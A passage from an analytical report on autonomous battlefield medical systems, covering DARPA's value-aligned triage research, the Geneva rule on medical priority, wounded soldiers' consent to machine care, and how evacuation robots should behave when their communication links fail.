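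The 85% figure, by contrast, matches DARPA's second-phase target for delegation. The two results are compatible because a forced choice counts a slight preference the same as a strong one. A medic who rates one system 3.1 out of 5 and the other 3.0 will pick the first every time, without trusting either very much. The result therefore doesn't show that 85% of medics would hand triage to the machine, since some might prefer to keep the decision themselves.

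Earlier tests were less consistent. In a trial with 32 medical professionals, Cohn and colleagues found no significant link between alignment and trust. After they shortened the scenarios and added injury scores, alignment predicted trust for "volume of life" but not for a second attribute, "quality of life", which favours patients likely to function well afterwards. A link for "quality of life" appeared only when the team rescored the same data with a new method. The new method may well be better, but researchers who keep adjusting a measure until it works can fool themselves, so the larger 2026 study is more convincing.

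### Trust is not evidence of better care

None of these tests measured whether patients did better, which follows from the programme's design. Turek (2024), in *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, defines trust as willingness to delegate and bases it on human attributes such as risk tolerance, whereas AI researchers would often look at error rates. That makes some sense for the value choice, which has no error rate, but much less for the medical estimate, which a machine can get wrong.

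DARPA tested the software's decisions separately from sensing. Its announcement excluded research on sensing, and the main tests supplied each casualty's details in a form the software could read. On a battlefield, those details would come from robots that still miss many of the important ones. Even if the software applied a medic's values perfectly, it could send the medic to the wrong casualty because a robot had missed a bleed.

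*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* makes the general argument that a rational person deciding whether to delegate to a machine should weigh how well its values match their own, how accurate its beliefs are, and what actions are open to it. Trusting a machine with every problem would require near-perfect alignment and complete confidence in its beliefs. But someone might sensibly prefer a machine with slightly different values that finds every tension pneumothorax to one that shares their values and finds only half of them.

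Another, less flattering explanation for the trust results is that people trust whoever agrees with them. Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, ran a pilot for the same programme with 263 civilians who had no medical training. When the AI made the same triage choices as they did, the odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as great. The participants had no expertise for the AI to match, so agreement was not evidence that either was right.

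McVay and colleagues report that the attributes predict behaviour outside a questionnaire. In a virtual reality exercise, people's scores predicted whom they treated first, whom they evacuated and how they reacted to threats. This supports the claim that the profiles measure something real about a medic, but it doesn't show whether the medic's tendencies are good.

### The Geneva rule

Under Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention of 1949, "only urgent medical reasons" justify treating one casualty before another. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) specifies in its legal casebook that nationality is not a valid reason. The rule protects wounded enemies as well as comrades, provided they have stopped fighting.

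Choosing either the sergeant or the private probably satisfies this rule, since the danger a patient is in and his chance of benefiting are both medical considerations. Neither searching for more casualties nor a medic's concern for his own safety obviously conflicts with it, because the duty is to give care as far as is practicable. It is odd to copy that concern into a robot, though, because the robot's caution would protect equipment rather than a medic's life.

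Affiliation focus and merit focus are much harder to defend. A medic who treats a man from his own company before a more badly wounded prisoner breaks the rule. Dstl describes a milder version, in which a medic favours someone from a similar military background when all the injuries are comparable. This is more arguable because someone has to go first, but a shared background is still not a medical reason. The medic could avoid the problem by going to the nearest casualty or drawing lots.

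Dstl's example of merit focus is whether to treat an injured attacker or his victim first. If blame could lower a casualty's priority, the rule would protect hardly any of the people it was written for, because a wounded enemy soldier is very often an attacker. This is a reason not to favour the victim, though many people would feel inclined to.

The programme would probably reply that measuring a tendency does not mean endorsing it. This is a fair defence of the measurement itself. If some medics favour their own unit, an army should want to know, and a test could help it train them or choose better models for its software. Researchers also need attributes on which people differ, because they cannot use an attribute that everyone shares to test whether alignment matters.

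But the In the Moment programme also builds systems that act on these tendencies, and it counts people's willingness to delegate to them as success. If the programme's theory is right, a medic who favours his own unit should be more willing to trust a machine that does the same, so the machine would score better for copying a bias that the law forbids.

DARPA's announcement did provide for ethical scrutiny, through a separate policy team that would explain defence policy and rules of engagement to the developers, advise on legal and ethical problems, and draft a certification model for triage software. DARPA's *When should machines decide?* (2024) introduces the programme's ethics advisers and asks whether AI should reflect trusted people's morals, and which characteristics matter most. However, the announcement left the choice of attributes to the research teams. McVay and colleagues present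 merit and affiliation as successfully aligned attributes, but they don't mention the Geneva rule or say whether a fielded system should exclude these attributes. Certification would be the obvious stage at which to exclude them.

Some of the pressure on the rule comes from outside AI research. Butler defends situational triage even though he concedes that it appears to conflict with humanitarian law, partly because winning quickly may be the best way to heal the most people. He considers it easier to justify in a just war, though both armies usually believe they are fighting one. In an early study of ten people, Cohn and colleagues had already measured how far people prioritise the success of the mission. An army that adopted situational triage could therefore ask for a "return to duty" setting. The software would apply it without the distress that Butler expects medics to feel, which is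 hard on them but also gives them a reason to object.

### When the machine advises and a medic decides

In the most familiar arrangement, the machine recommends an order and a medic accepts or changes it. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) presents the company's In the Moment work as supporting human judgement and not overriding it, which fits this arrangement. But DARPA's announcement excluded systems that need a human to make the hard decisions during operation.

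A machine's advice on whom to treat first is no use if nobody is there to take it, or if the link to a remote medic has failed. Even a medic standing next to the patient can follow bad advice because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it. A medic who has been awake for thirty hours, with twelve people calling for him, has a strong incentive to accept the system's first choice.

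In a hypothetical example, the machine puts 10 out of 100 casualties in the wrong category. A rested medic spots eight of these mistakes and an exhausted one spots three, so the number left uncorrected rises from two to seven. In both cases, a human is recorded as having approved all 100 decisions. The exhausted medic might have made 15 mistakes working alone, so the machine may still have helped. But his approval protected the casualties much less than someone reading the record would assume.

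Deference also varies from person to person. *Passing the Buck to AI* (2025) examined 810 people and found that those who usually make decisions in different ways also relied on AI advice differently. Some people may therefore be more vulnerable to bad advice, and an interface that is safe for one medic might not be safe for another.

Explanations may not fix this. In the pilot by Smith and colleagues, explanations had the most effect on people who already agreed with the AI, and seemed to reinforce trust more than create it. Tuning the machine to the medic could make matters worse, because a second opinion is less useful when it reflects the medic's own tendencies. If both underrate quiet casualties, he will take the machine's matching assessment as confirmation.

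One partial remedy is for medics to make their own quick judgement before seeing the machine's. This takes time, so it may be practical only for the most serious cases or when the last two candidates for a vehicle are close in priority. The screen could also show measurements, such as a breathing rate of 34, before it shows a rank.

### When the machine applies a published protocol

A machine could instead follow rules that an army has published. *Supplement A (Triage in TCCC) to TCCC Guidelines*, part of the US guidance on battlefield first aid, sets out two passes. The first identifies people who are dying now and need immediate lifesaving care. The second sorts casualties into urgent, priority and routine by their need for treatment and evacuation.

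The main advantage of a protocol is that people make the value choice openly and in advance. Doctors, lawyers and soldiers can read the rules and object to them, and a casualty's place in the queue does not depend on whose profile the software is using. Permission to apply the protocol would be a form of pre-delegated authority.

A protocol fails when it can't rank casualties within a category, for example when ten people are urgent and the vehicle holds two. It also fails when its inputs are wrong or out of date. Under the US system, a casualty who needs major treatment at once may be classed as urgent if the resources exist, but as routine if they do not and he is expected to die. A machine with no record that the surgical team has just received more blood could needlessly leave him behind.

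Publishing a rule doesn't make it lawful. A machine would apply a protocol that put lightly wounded soldiers first as consistently as it would apply one based on medical need.

### When the machine follows a chosen person

DARPA's announcement describes a hypothetical field hospital whose commander, an experienced trauma surgeon, tunes the software to her own attributes before using it. She would probably be held responsible for its decisions anyway, which is a good reason to make it decide as she would. The tuned software could also make choices that a protocol leaves open, such as which two of the ten urgent casualties go first.

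This arrangement fails if she has bad or unlawful tendencies, because the software would apply them to every patient, even while she is asleep. It may also fail in situations the test questions did not cover. She might favour saving the most lives in a written scenario, then change her mind when she meets the patients. Cohn and colleagues would treat some such shifts as the same underlying value expressed in a new situation, but a profile based on six or twelve questions is hardly enough to distinguish these reliably from changes in her values.

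Choosing whose judgment the software follows is also a value choice. DARPA expected a reference group of about three to five trusted experts, and its announcement required first-phase software to match the largest cluster of attributes among them. With five experts, three could set the pattern for a whole force and the other two would have no influence, even though DARPA's premise is that trusted experts can reasonably disagree. If each hospital used its own commander's profile, two soldiers with identical wounds could get different priority at different hospitals. That already happens with human surgeons, but with software the difference would come from a setting that somebody had approved.

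The published protocol is the safest starting point for a machine working alone, because other people can check it before anyone is hurt. A trusted person's attributes could then help it choose within a category, but only attributes that concern medical need or benefit. The software should discard any option that breaks the Geneva rule before it calculates which remaining option is closest to the target. A medic who is present and has time to look at the patient should be able to overrule the result.

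The army would still have to decide between the sergeant and the private. If it wants the machine to save the most lives, it should state that in the protocol, where medics, and soldiers who may one day be in the sergeant's position, can read it before the battle. None of these arrangements lets the sergeant himself choose whether to give up his place.

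## Can a wounded soldier consent to care by a machine, or refuse it?

Many wounded soldiers can make a real choice about riding in a robot, because the ride is easy to understand. Far fewer could make one about treatment that software selects, and a US soldier has little legal power to refuse emergency treatment of any kind. His view of being carried or treated by a robot still matters, partly because he may know something that the operator doesn't.

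### What consent requires

Consent is valid if the person has the capacity to decide, knows what he is agreeing to, and is free to say no. Capacity means he can understand the information, remember it long enough to weigh it, and communicate a choice. It can differ from one decision to another and change over time. A soldier who has lost two litres of blood may be able to agree to leave a dugout but not to compare a drug pump with waiting for a medic, and an hour later he may be unable to do either.

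Blood loss, low oxygen and head injuries can all cause confusion. Strong painkillers can add to it, since morphine makes people drowsy and ketamine can make them feel detached from their surroundings. Michigan State University's *HRPP Manual Section 6-9-E*, a guide to research ethics, adds that emergency patients may have no time to think about the risks.

The robots in DARPA's competition check whether a casualty responds to speech, but a soldier can open his eyes on request without knowing where he is. A remote medic would learn more by asking him to explain in his own words what is about to happen to him.

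Rank makes it harder for a wounded soldier to refuse. "Do you want to go in the robot?" sounds like an order when a platoon commander asks it, and the comrades who have come into the open to load him won't want a long discussion. But the lack of a good alternative doesn't by itself invalidate his consent. Doctors accept consent to emergency surgery from patients who agree because they would otherwise die.

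### When there is no time to ask

In civilian medicine, the emergency exception lets doctors treat a patient without consent if he cannot make decisions, delay would seriously harm him, and nobody can decide for him in time. The law presumes he would have agreed. This presumption covers only the treatment the emergency requires and ends when he can decide again. A refusal he made earlier, while able to decide, normally overrides it.

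Whether presumed consent extends to a machine depends on the alternative. An unconscious soldier with a tension pneumothorax, an hour from help, would probably accept a needle from any device that usually places it correctly. If a medic is five minutes away, it is much harder to presume he would choose the machine. It is also hard to presume he would accept a device whose risks nobody has measured.

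The US Army's *AR 600-20 Army Command Policy* (2026), in force since 15 April, goes further than the civilian rule by allowing emergency care "with or without the Soldier's permission". This covers immediate action to save life, limb, sight or body tissue, or to prevent undue suffering, which includes most of what an evacuation robot might do. A clear-headed soldier who refuses a chest needle could therefore be given one anyway. The previous edition, *Army Command Policy* (2025), had the same rule.

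However, the policy lets the attending physician decide what counts as emergency care. A doctor watching by video could arguably fill that role, but calling a program the "attending physician" would stretch the term, and after link loss there might be no physician to ask. The policy therefore gives much stronger support to a doctor who overrides a refusal than to software that does.

Refusing other care starts a slower process. A medical board considers whether the treatment is an established procedure and what special risks it carries, though the policy generally treats refusal as unreasonable unless there is substantial evidence that the treatment is medically inadvisable. If the Surgeon General approves the board's findings and the soldier still refuses, a senior commander can order him to accept the treatment, and he faces discipline or discharge if he disobeys. A soldier who refused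 planned surgery by an autonomous robot would have a good case today because such surgery is far from an established procedure.

Religious objections could be a problem for automatic treatment. Under the policy, soldiers whose beliefs prohibit blood transfusions can ask for an accommodation, but the emergency paragraph doesn't cover whether it still applies when they are bleeding to death. A medic might know about the objection, but someone would have to enter it into ReFit, which starts with whole blood.

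### A ride, a remote doctor and a program

A soldier who climbs into an evacuation capsule agrees to be transported, but this does not mean he agrees to an injection from a robotic arm inside it, even if a remote specialist must approve each procedure, as with iMEDCAP. The two decisions differ in what he needs to know and how easily he can change his mind.

| What he accepts | What he needs to know | When he can change his mind |
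|---|---|---|
| Transport in an uncrewed vehicle | The destination and likely duration, that he will be alone, and what to do if the vehicle stops | On the ground, if he can move and get out, but not in the air |
| Treatment directed from afar | Who is deciding, who is beside him, and who takes over if the link fails | Until he is under anaesthetic or can no longer speak to anyone |
| Treatment chosen by software | What no human will check, how well it has been tested, and what it can miss | Only while he can use a stop control or reach someone who can |

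A few words may be enough to get someone's consent to transport by a machine. *Wild Video Shows Ukrainian Troops Evacuate Babushka With a Military Robot* (Wilkins, 2026) describes how operators in the Third Army Corps sent a UGV to a 77-year-old woman who was struggling to leave Lyman. They had attached a message reading "grandma, sit down", and she did. She was a civilian and could have ignored it, but a commander could probably order a soldier aboard, since US doctrine treats casualty evacuation as a command responsibility.

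A soldier with a choice would want to know his chances. One Ukrainian serviceman, speaking to LB.ua (2026), asked how often a robot is hit while carrying a casualty back, and how often it never reaches the casualty. Ukraine publishes no success rate, so an operator can't honestly give a figure, but he can describe the threats on the route and what will probably happen if the soldier stays.

Soldiers could learn much of this before anyone is hurt. Nataliia, an engineer who works with MAUL, told ArmyInform that she had been inside its capsule during training. A soldier would probably learn more from ten minutes inside with the lid closed than from a form, and the exercise might show who panics in small spaces.

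For remote surgery, consent has to be discussed before the anaesthetic. The patient needs to know that the robot will probably stop if the connection fails, who will then remove it, and whether that person can finish the operation or only pack the wound. A warning that the connection may fail is too vague by itself. If nobody on site can finish the operation, the patient might prefer to wait for a surgeon, provided his injury allows that.

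Treatment chosen by software is the hardest to explain to a wounded soldier. He doesn't need to understand the algorithm, any more than patients need to understand the chemistry of a painkiller, but he does need to know the facts that could change his decision, for example that no clinician will check each dose, that the main evidence comes from pigs, and that the program may mistake a collapsed lung for blood loss.

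### When the treatment is an experiment

Getting better evidence than pig studies provide would eventually require trials on wounded people. Some research already takes place close to the fighting, and the 2026 MHSRS programme included a talk on running a clinical trial in an active combat zone in Ukraine.

Under section 980 of Title 10 of the US Code, the Defense Department may not fund research on a human subject unless the subject gives informed consent in advance. A legal representative can consent instead if the research is meant to benefit the subject. The Secretary of Defense may waive the consent requirement for a specific project to develop a medical product that the armed forces need, provided the project may directly benefit the subject and complies with all other laws. GovInfo's *Title 10—Armed Forces* shows that in December 2023 Congress let the Secretary delegate this power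 to the under secretary for research and engineering. PolicyRisk's *Limitation on Use of Humans as Experimental Subjects* had the same wording in April 2026, although that copy apparently left out one recent act, Public Law 119-60.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has its own rule for emergency research on the drugs and devices it regulates, 21 CFR 50.24. In FDA's *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent* (1996), the agency called it a "narrow exception" to consent. The text in eCFR's *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research*, current to 13 August 2026, lists no amendment since then. An ethics committee, with the agreement of a physician who is not otherwise involved in the trial, must find that:

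- the patients' lives are in danger, and existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory;
- their condition prevents them from consenting, and treatment cannot wait for a representative;
- researchers have no reasonable way to identify in advance who is likely to become eligible;
- animal studies and other evidence suggest that the treatment could directly benefit them at a reasonable risk;
- the trial would not be practicable without the exception.

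Researchers must also consult the communities the patients will come from, publish their plans and results, and set up an independent committee to monitor the data. They must try to reach a representative, or at least a relative who can object, while there is still time to treat. They must tell the patient what happened as soon as possible and let him leave the trial without penalty.

A Defense Department-funded trial of an experimental drug pump on unconscious soldiers would need both the FDA exception and a waiver under section 980. A Defense Department component would also have to review the trial before it began, according to the University of Oklahoma Health Sciences Center's *DoD Research*.

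The condition about identifying patients in advance is harder for an army to meet than for a city hospital, which can't know who will be in a car crash next month. An army doesn't know who will be wounded either, but it knows who is in the battalion going to the front and could ask all of them for consent beforehand. The easier it is to ask them, the weaker the case for skipping consent.

These research rules don't cover ordinary care. According to Michigan State University, the Defense Department does not count activities done solely for diagnosis or treatment under its force health protection programmes as human-subject research. That makes sense for a medic's daily work, but it gives an army a reason to call the use of an unproven machine "care". If the army installs new software in half its vehicles to compare death rates, it is running a trial, even if it calls this care.

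### Asking soldiers before they deploy

A soldier can make a much better decision when he is healthy and has time to think than when he is in shock. He can ask questions, talk to his family and record a refusal that nobody would otherwise know about. His agreement might also satisfy the requirement for advance consent to research.

The form would have to be fairly specific. "I accept care by autonomous systems" could mean anything from an oxygen valve to abdominal surgery. It would be more useful for a soldier to say that he accepts a chest needle from a particular device if no medic can reach him within fifteen minutes, but no surgery without a surgeon. A form that listed every injury and machine would be as useless as a vague one, because nobody would read it. Perhaps ten choices, grouped by how hard each treatment is to reverse, would be manageable.

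Software also changes after people have agreed to it. A soldier who accepted a pump in March has not considered an update in June that lets it give a new drug. His consent should lapse when the machine gains a new function or when new evidence substantially changes the risk. He may also feel differently once he is wounded, so what he says then should replace his earlier decision if he still has the capacity to decide.

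The more serious objection is that a soldier may not be able to answer freely. If a company commander hands out the consent forms and waits, anyone who refuses does so in front of the person who writes his evaluation. For research, APAN's *DoDI 3216.02 Requirements* lists rules that forbid superiors to influence their subordinates' decisions or attend the consent process. An army could extend those rules to ordinary care by having a medic from another unit explain the options and collect the answers privately. Some pressure would remain, since research on military personnel needs command approval and soldiers can guess what their commander wants.

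Defenders of a simpler system could reply that soldiers already take much bigger risks under orders, so an army that can send a man across a minefield does not obviously need his consent to send a robot to fetch him. This argument is good for transport but weaker for treatment. Crossing the minefield serves the mission, while treatment is mainly for the soldier's benefit, so he has a better claim to decide whether to accept it.

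On balance, advance consent is worth having for experimental care and for treatment chosen by software, mainly because it lets soldiers refuse. Soldiers who refuse the software should still get a place in the vehicle, and those who consent should not be held responsible for its faults. If a soldier's form is missing, the emergency exception should still apply, since most people would presumably rather live. The US Army would have to change its policy to make a refusal binding, because at present a doctor could override it in an emergency.

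### A door that opens from the inside

Euromaidan Press' *This Ukrainian 344-kg armored capsule keeps wounded soldier in constant contact* describes the Murakha CaseEvak, a ground robot that the Ukrainian company Robotized Complexes built to carry one casualty. The steel capsule has heating, ventilation, cameras and two-way audio, and the casualty can open an emergency door from inside. The operator can use radio, mobile networks, Starlink or a fibre-optic cable, so the conversation can continue if one channel is jammed.

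These features let a casualty refuse at several points. He can say no before the door closes, ask the operator to stop on the way, and get out by himself if nobody answers. The operator can also use the voice link to explain what is happening and judge whether the casualty understands, much as someone kept talking to Private Spartak in his capsule.

Being able to get out of the robot also matters for the casualty's safety. Andriy Kushnerov, who commands a UGV platoon in the Da Vinci Wolves battalion, told LB.ua that MAUL's closed capsule protects the casualty but can be hard to get out of if something goes wrong. ArmyInform's *Human life is more important than a piece of metal* (2026) reports that a ground robot fell into a dam during an evacuation, and soldiers from another position had to collect the wounded man. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian robot survives artillery, mines and FPVs to save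 wounded soldier* reports that heavy fire cut communications with another robot for an hour and a half while a casualty was aboard.

The description of the Murakha's features comes from its maker's announcement, which is weak evidence of how well they work under fire. If the door needs electricity, for instance, a hit that cuts the power could trap the passenger, so a mechanical release would be safer. A passenger who is unconscious or has two broken legs couldn't get out even if the door opened.

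### The casualty who tries to get out

Suppose a man with a head injury starts pulling at the door while the vehicle crosses open ground with drones overhead. He tells the operator he has to get home. He almost certainly lacks capacity for this decision, and a fall, a mine or a drone could kill him within seconds of leaving. Keeping him inside is easy to justify on the same grounds as emergency treatment.

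An operator in a control room may struggle to tell a confused passenger from one whose capsule is filling with smoke. The passenger knows best what is happening inside the capsule but usually knows less than the operator about the danger outside. UNITED24 Media quotes a soldier who survived a drone strike on his capsule as saying there was no sound of the drone.

Some invented figures show why this matters. Say that 40% of people who climb out in the open die, 10% of those who stay in an undamaged capsule die, and everyone who stays in a burning or sinking one dies. If p is the share of attempts to leave that are due to a real danger inside, the death rates are:

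door always opens = 0.40

door always locked = 0.10 × (1 − p) + 1.00 × p = 0.10 + 0.90p

operator always judges correctly = 0.10 × (1 − p) + 0.40 × p = 0.10 + 0.30p

With these figures, a locked door saves more people than a free one when fewer than a third of the attempts are due to a real danger. If the share is 10%, 19 people die per 100 attempts with the locked door, 40 with the free door, and 13 with a perfect operator. Real operators will make mistakes, but cameras, smoke and water sensors, and a few simple questions should help.

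As long as the link works, the operator should be able to hold the door shut briefly while he talks to the passenger and looks for fire or water. If he sees either, he should stop the vehicle and open the door. Otherwise he can keep it closed until the vehicle reaches cover. A passenger who answers sensibly and still wants to leave, perhaps because he recognises a friendly position, should be able to get out there.

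US Army policy allows detention on closed wards to protect a soldier from harmful acts, which is probably the nearest existing rule. But a ward has staff who can unlock the door in a fire. Once a capsule loses its link, nobody can do that for the soldier inside. Whatever cut the link may also have damaged the vehicle, so a soldier who tries to leave is more likely to have a good reason. The vehicle should then stop, warn him aloud about the danger outside, and let the door open.

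## What should the machine do when its human supervisor cannot be reached?

Besides the problem of the door, a capsule that loses its link must either keep moving or stay where it is, and any drug pump aboard must either keep running or stop. Stopping is usually a sensible default for an empty robot, but it can be the most dangerous choice when a wounded person is inside. People therefore have to decide before the mission how long the vehicle should wait and what it may do after that.

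### How links fail

A jammer broadcasts noise on the operator's frequency so that the robot's receiver can no longer pick out commands. Small Wars Journal's *The Robot Medics of Ukraine's Frontline* (2025) describes analogue radio as highly vulnerable to jamming. Ukrainian crews also suffer interference from their own side's jammers, according to the Modern War Institute. Jamming satellite navigation can also disrupt a Starlink connection, because the terminal has to work out its own position before it can connect. CEPA's *Mechanical Medics Transform Ukraine's Frontline* reports that heavy jamming can cut the connection completely, so a robot may lose its link and its position at once.

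Terrain is a more ordinary cause of lost contact. A ground robot's antenna sits low, so a ditch, building or line of trees can block the signal. Jorge Rivero, who drove a bomb-disposal robot in Afghanistan in 2013, writes for the Modern War Institute that losing line of sight was his team's most common cause of mission failure. The team leader then had to walk up to the bomb and disarm it by hand.

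Satellite networks can also fail everywhere at once. On the night of 24 July 2025, a software failure at Starlink cut off Ukrainian units along the entire front for about two and a half hours. A second Starlink terminal on the robot would not have restored the connection. *Ukraine says Starlink's global outage hit its military communications* (Hunder, 2025) quotes the commander of Ukraine's drone forces as saying that crews carried out combat missions without video. He reported the outage at 10:41 p.m., during the hours when Ukrainian units prefer to move their wounded.

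The supplier, or a government behind it, can also restrict access. SpaceX began cutting off fast-moving Starlink terminals in early 2026 to stop Russian drones from using them, as Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026) explains. Ukrainian terminals kept working because they had access to Starshield, the military version, but that exemption failed without warning on 14 October 2026. Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) gives cut-off speeds from 72 to 161 kilometres an hour, depending on the machine and the unit, while Meduza puts the lowest threshold at 60 to 80. Some drones lost contact for 10 to 20 seconds at a time, according to The Straits Times' *Ukraine says SpaceX limits Starlink operations, disrupting military* (2026).

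Ukraine regained Starlink access after more than a week (Cirrone, 2026, *Ukraine regains critical Starlink service after restrictions disrupt drone operations*). In November, Ukrainian officials complained of a new speed limit of 161 kilometres an hour. SpaceX told Altman that nothing had changed (2026, *Ukraine Says Starshield Disruptions Are Back As U.S. Negotiators Meet With Putin*), but two soldiers told Cook that the restrictions were still in place (2026, *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits*).

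These limits probably did not affect the ground robots. The MAUL that fetched two men in November 2025 had a top speed of 40 kilometres an hour that night, well below the lowest reported threshold. An aerial evacuation would come much closer to the limit. The hexacopter that carried a wounded soldier ten days before the restrictions began averaged about 50 kilometres an hour, and Ukrainian crews use Starlink to fly large hexacopters. If that aircraft had lost contact for 10 to 20 seconds, it would have flown 140 to 280 metres without anyone controlling it while the soldier hung underneath.

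Euromaidan Press' *Russia's ground drones lost Starlink* reports that after Russian units permanently lost access, soldiers had to walk with their ground robots and steer them from handheld consoles. A robot that needs an escort on foot loses most of its value for evacuation. The account comes from a Ukrainian commander, who has an obvious interest in describing Russian difficulties, but it is plausible.

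### Several links instead of one

The usual remedy is to put several kinds of link on the same robot. The 92nd Assault Brigade's UGV company uses Starlink, Wi-Fi bridges, fibre-optic cable and mesh networks, in which each radio passes on the others' signals. One of its robots has 16 connection points and switches automatically to whichever works best. The typical range is about seven kilometres, but a small aircraft carrying a transmitter can extend this to 30. The company sometimes sends a second robot ahead as a relay, CEPA reports.

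Fibre-optic cable is immune to jamming because the signal never travels through the air. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a Ukrainian technology executive, told Small Wars Journal that attaching it to ground robots might solve the immediate problem. However, a shell splinter or another vehicle can cut the cable, and a robot that turns round to bring a casualty back may drive over its own line. Cutting the cable ends the connection permanently, whereas a lost radio link often returns after a few seconds.

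Extra links help most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose a robot has three links, each down 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three are down together only 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But if half of each link's downtime comes from one shared cause, such as a drone hit that cuts the robot's power, the robot is out of contact about 5% of the time, or fifty times as often. Three radios on one battery are therefore a much weaker safeguard than three that fail independently. Extra links also raise the price, which is already holding back wider use of these machines.

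### 1.7 kilometres in two and a half hours

The clearest account of link loss with a casualty aboard comes from Eugene, who commands the 92nd Brigade's UGV company. He was navigating for another unit as its robot carried a wounded soldier along a road in full view of Russian drones. The unit relied on Starlink alone, and he told CEPA that the connection dropped every five metres. The robot took two and a half hours to cover 1.7 kilometres.

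If he meant five metres literally, the link failed about 340 times, or once every 26 seconds. Eugene put the robot's survival down to luck and guessed that 95 out of 100 missions like it would fail. His company, which layers its links, had lost two robots in its last 60 missions. The comparison suggests that relying on a single unreliable link can greatly increase losses, but it isn't a fair test of layering because the routes and the drones overhead were surely different.

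The casualty survived, as did the passenger in another robot that lost communications for an hour and a half under heavy fire. These outcomes are a poor guide to the danger, because crews have less reason to tell journalists about missions in which they lose a robot and its passenger.

Goldshmidt (2026), in *AI-Enabled Autonomous Casualty Evacuation in Large-Scale Combat Operations*, argues for autonomy rather than ever more complicated remote control. He offers a research agenda with no trial results. Still, Eugene's mission supports the argument for one modest ability, driving the next twenty metres without an operator. A robot that could have done this would have crossed most of those gaps without stopping.

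### Five things a robot can do by itself

Stopping is the simplest fallback behaviour. It needs no map, avoids driving the robot into hazards such as a river, and works well if the link comes back in a few seconds. If the robot is empty, the worst likely result is losing a machine that costs about $10,000. Stopping is much more dangerous with a passenger aboard. Charukhov estimates that a Russian drone can find and reach the robot in 10 to 15 minutes, and meanwhile the passenger may be bleeding or getting colder.

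**Retreating to the last point with signal** is a good choice when the robot has just driven behind a hill. The robot records signal strength as it drives, then backs along its own tracks until the connection returns and the supervisor can choose another route. If a jammer caused the loss, that last point may no longer have signal. In a network-wide outage like Starlink's in July 2025, a robot that relied on Starlink could reverse all the way to its starting point without reconnecting.

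**Going home** is a common default for small commercial drones, which fly back to where they took off. On an evacuation, its effect depends on the direction of travel. An empty robot that turns back on the way out leaves the casualty waiting, but a robot already carrying the casualty would be heading home anyway. Returning by the same route helps because the robot has recorded it and got through once, although a drone may have dropped a mine there since.

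**Continuing** to the original destination avoids the delay but requires the most capable software. The robot has to follow a road without satellite navigation, recognise a new crater in time to avoid it, and make decisions without the crew's judgement. Militarnyi reports that the crew learned a Russian drone was nearby and sped up as much as possible before the drone strike in which an armoured capsule protected its passenger. A robot that had lost contact would have needed its own rule for when to sacrifice a smooth ride for speed.

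**Seeking shelter** is an option between stopping and driving on. The planners mark culverts, walls and patches of woodland in advance, and the robot goes to the nearest. But cover from drones can also block satellite signals. Trees interfere with Starlink, so a robot hidden under them might never detect that the network is back unless it came out at intervals to check or released a small antenna. If the shelter is next to a friendly position, soldiers can take the passenger out, as they did after the drone strike, but the robot may also lead drones to them.

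None of these suits every failure. The robot can sometimes tell why contact was lost, because jamming raises the noise on a radio channel while a hill only weakens the signal. It also needs a way to distinguish planned silence from a lost link. The vehicle the US Army asked for in 2026, for example, has to limit its transmissions near the troops, and it should not turn back when its supervisor goes quiet as planned.

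The robot's direction of travel and whether it is carrying a passenger matter at least as much as why contact was lost. An empty robot's rule is to stop and wait. Pressing the proposed "patient-on-board" button could also replace that rule with one that limits the wait.

Losing the link also cuts off voice contact with the casualty in the capsule. The medical battalion that rescued Private "Spartak" believes that talking to a casualty helps keep him psychologically stable, ArmyInform reports. A recorded message is a poor substitute, but hearing that the link has failed and that the vehicle will move again in four minutes might make him less likely to climb out.

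### How long should it wait?

Whether the machine should wait for the link or drive on depends on two risks. The figures here are invented to show how the choice works.

Suppose that a stationary passenger faces a hazard of 0.6 per hour from drones and his wounds together. That is about a 1% chance of dying in each minute. Over a full hour it comes to 45%, not 60%, because the number of people still at risk shrinks as some of them die:

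chance of dying during a wait of t hours = 1 − e^(−0.6t)

Suppose also that driving on alone adds a 10% risk of a fatal mishap, such as hitting a mine that the operator would have steered around. The two risks are equal when:

t = −ln(1 − 0.10) ÷ 0.6 ≈ 0.176 hours ≈ 10.5 minutes

If the link will be back in five minutes, the robot should wait. If it will take twenty, the robot should go now. The answer changes a great deal with the inputs:

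| Added risk of driving on alone | Hazard 0.2 per hour | Hazard 0.6 per hour | Hazard 1.2 per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6 minutes | 2 minutes | 1 minute |
| 10% | 32 minutes | 10.5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 30% | 107 minutes | 36 minutes | 18 minutes |

The highest hazard in the table is plausible. Eugene's guess that 95% of such missions would fail in two and a half hours implies a hazard of 1.2 per hour. He was talking about losing the mission, though, which a passenger in an armoured capsule can survive. If the robot had driven through the gaps at 5 kilometres an hour, the trip would have taken about 20 minutes. At the same hazard, about a third of missions would have failed instead of 95%, not counting failures caused by the robot's own driving mistakes.

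The calculation assumes that the danger stays constant during the wait. It may instead be low for the first few minutes and then rise sharply, once a drone could have arrived. Short waits would then be safer than the table indicates, and long ones much more dangerous. The calculation also assumes that the rest of the journey is equally dangerous whether the robot leaves now or later, which is wrong if dawn is an hour away.

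The most doubtful assumption is that anyone knows when the link will return. It would be a mistake to read the result as a rule to wait ten and a half minutes and then go. A robot that follows this rule during a long outage exposes its passenger to a 10% risk while it waits and another 10% when it drives on, which leaves him an 81% chance of surviving both.

A better rule looks at the next minute. Waiting one more minute costs about a 1% chance of death. If the link does return, the passenger avoids the 10% risk of going alone. With these figures, waiting is worthwhile only while the chance that the link will return in the next minute is above about 9%:

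0.01 × 0.90 ÷ 0.10 = 0.09

Suppose nine in ten outages are brief, averaging one minute, and the rest last for hours. At first the outage is probably brief, so the robot should wait. Each minute without contact makes a long outage more likely. After about four and a half minutes, the chance that the outage is of the brief kind has fallen to 9%, and the robot should leave.

An army could estimate some of these numbers. Its robots could log the length of every outage, and planners could set a separate time limit for each stretch of road. The risk of driving on unsupervised would be much harder to estimate, because planners can measure it only by letting robots drive that way, at first without passengers.

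### When the supervisor is busy

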